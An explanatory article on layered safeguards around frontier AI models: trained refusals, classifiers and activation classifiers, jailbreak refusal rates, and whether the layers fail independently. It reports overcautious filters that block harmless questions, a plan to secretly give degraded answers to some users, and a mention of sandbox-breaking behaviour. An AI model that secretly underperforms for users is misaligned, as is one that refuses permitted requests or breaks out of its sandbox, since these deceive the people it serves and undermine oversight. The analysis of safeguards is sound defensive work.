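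Developers can use the written reasoning to find an unclear rule, but it isn't proof of how the model reached its decision. The *Technical Report* (2025) lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the problems OpenAI observed, meaning the reasoning itself can contain things the model made up.

### Layers around the newest models

OpenAI also runs its own checks, separately from any that developers add. *Path to Astra* lists OpenAI's layers as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and later detection and disruption of misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyberattacks. These classifiers use activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, which makes them less clearly external to the model and gives them information that a text-only filter lacks.

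Some layers are simpler. An October 2025 OpenAI diagram of safeguards includes reasoning models, but also blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send a scrambled identifier for each end user with every request, to help OpenAI trace misuse of the API. With these identifiers, OpenAI is less likely to disrupt access for a developer's other users if one person breaks the rules. The guide still recommends the Moderation endpoint and suggests that developers may prefer to build their own filter.

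OpenAI has meanwhile kept improving the refusals. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in 12 for the other layers to catch.

The improvement may not last from one version to the next. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI writes that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol because they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. A separate filter gives a company some protection when retraining weakens a model's refusals in this way.

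Anthropic relies on external filters even more visibly. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, whose classifiers block many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Trained refusals alone would not allow this arrangement, because they are part of the model and both products would have them.

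When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the flagged requests were harmless. One of them was "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The model itself rarely over-refused in the areas that Anthropic reported, but the safeguard was overcautious about the protein question.

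Anthropic had also planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using Fable 5 to develop competing language models. Critics objected that users couldn't trust the answers they got, and within about a day Anthropic agreed to openly switch such users to Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic then loosened the filters in stages. By August 2026 it had cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. But Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin and expected to keep blocking some harmless uses. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

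A fall in blocks could mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks, or both. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. If so, the fall came mainly from fewer false alarms, but the number of blocks isn't enough to confirm this.

### Do the layers fail independently?

People can defeat either safeguard, and a second layer helps much less if both tend to fail on the same requests. OpenAI's 91.5% figure measures the model's refusals, not how many of the remaining requests the classifiers would have stopped. Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but that conclusion doesn't separate each layer's contribution. Neither company's evidence shows that the two layers fail independently.

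Fable 5 shows that the layers can make different mistakes on harmless requests, since the filter reacted to a question about protein while the model rarely over-refused. This is weak evidence about dangerous requests, where both layers may misjudge the same text. Activation classifiers could be especially prone to this because they use the model's activations, which may contain little to detect if the model doesn't represent a request as dangerous.

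A direct test would run the same attacks against the model alone, the filter alone and the two together. If the model failed on 8.5% of the attacks, the filter missed 20% (an invented figure) and their failures were independent, 20% of that 8.5%, or about 1.7% of the attacks, would get past both. A much higher rate would mean that the two tend to fail on the same attacks. The testers would also need to design attacks against the combined system, because a determined attacker will keep looking for a request that gets past both.
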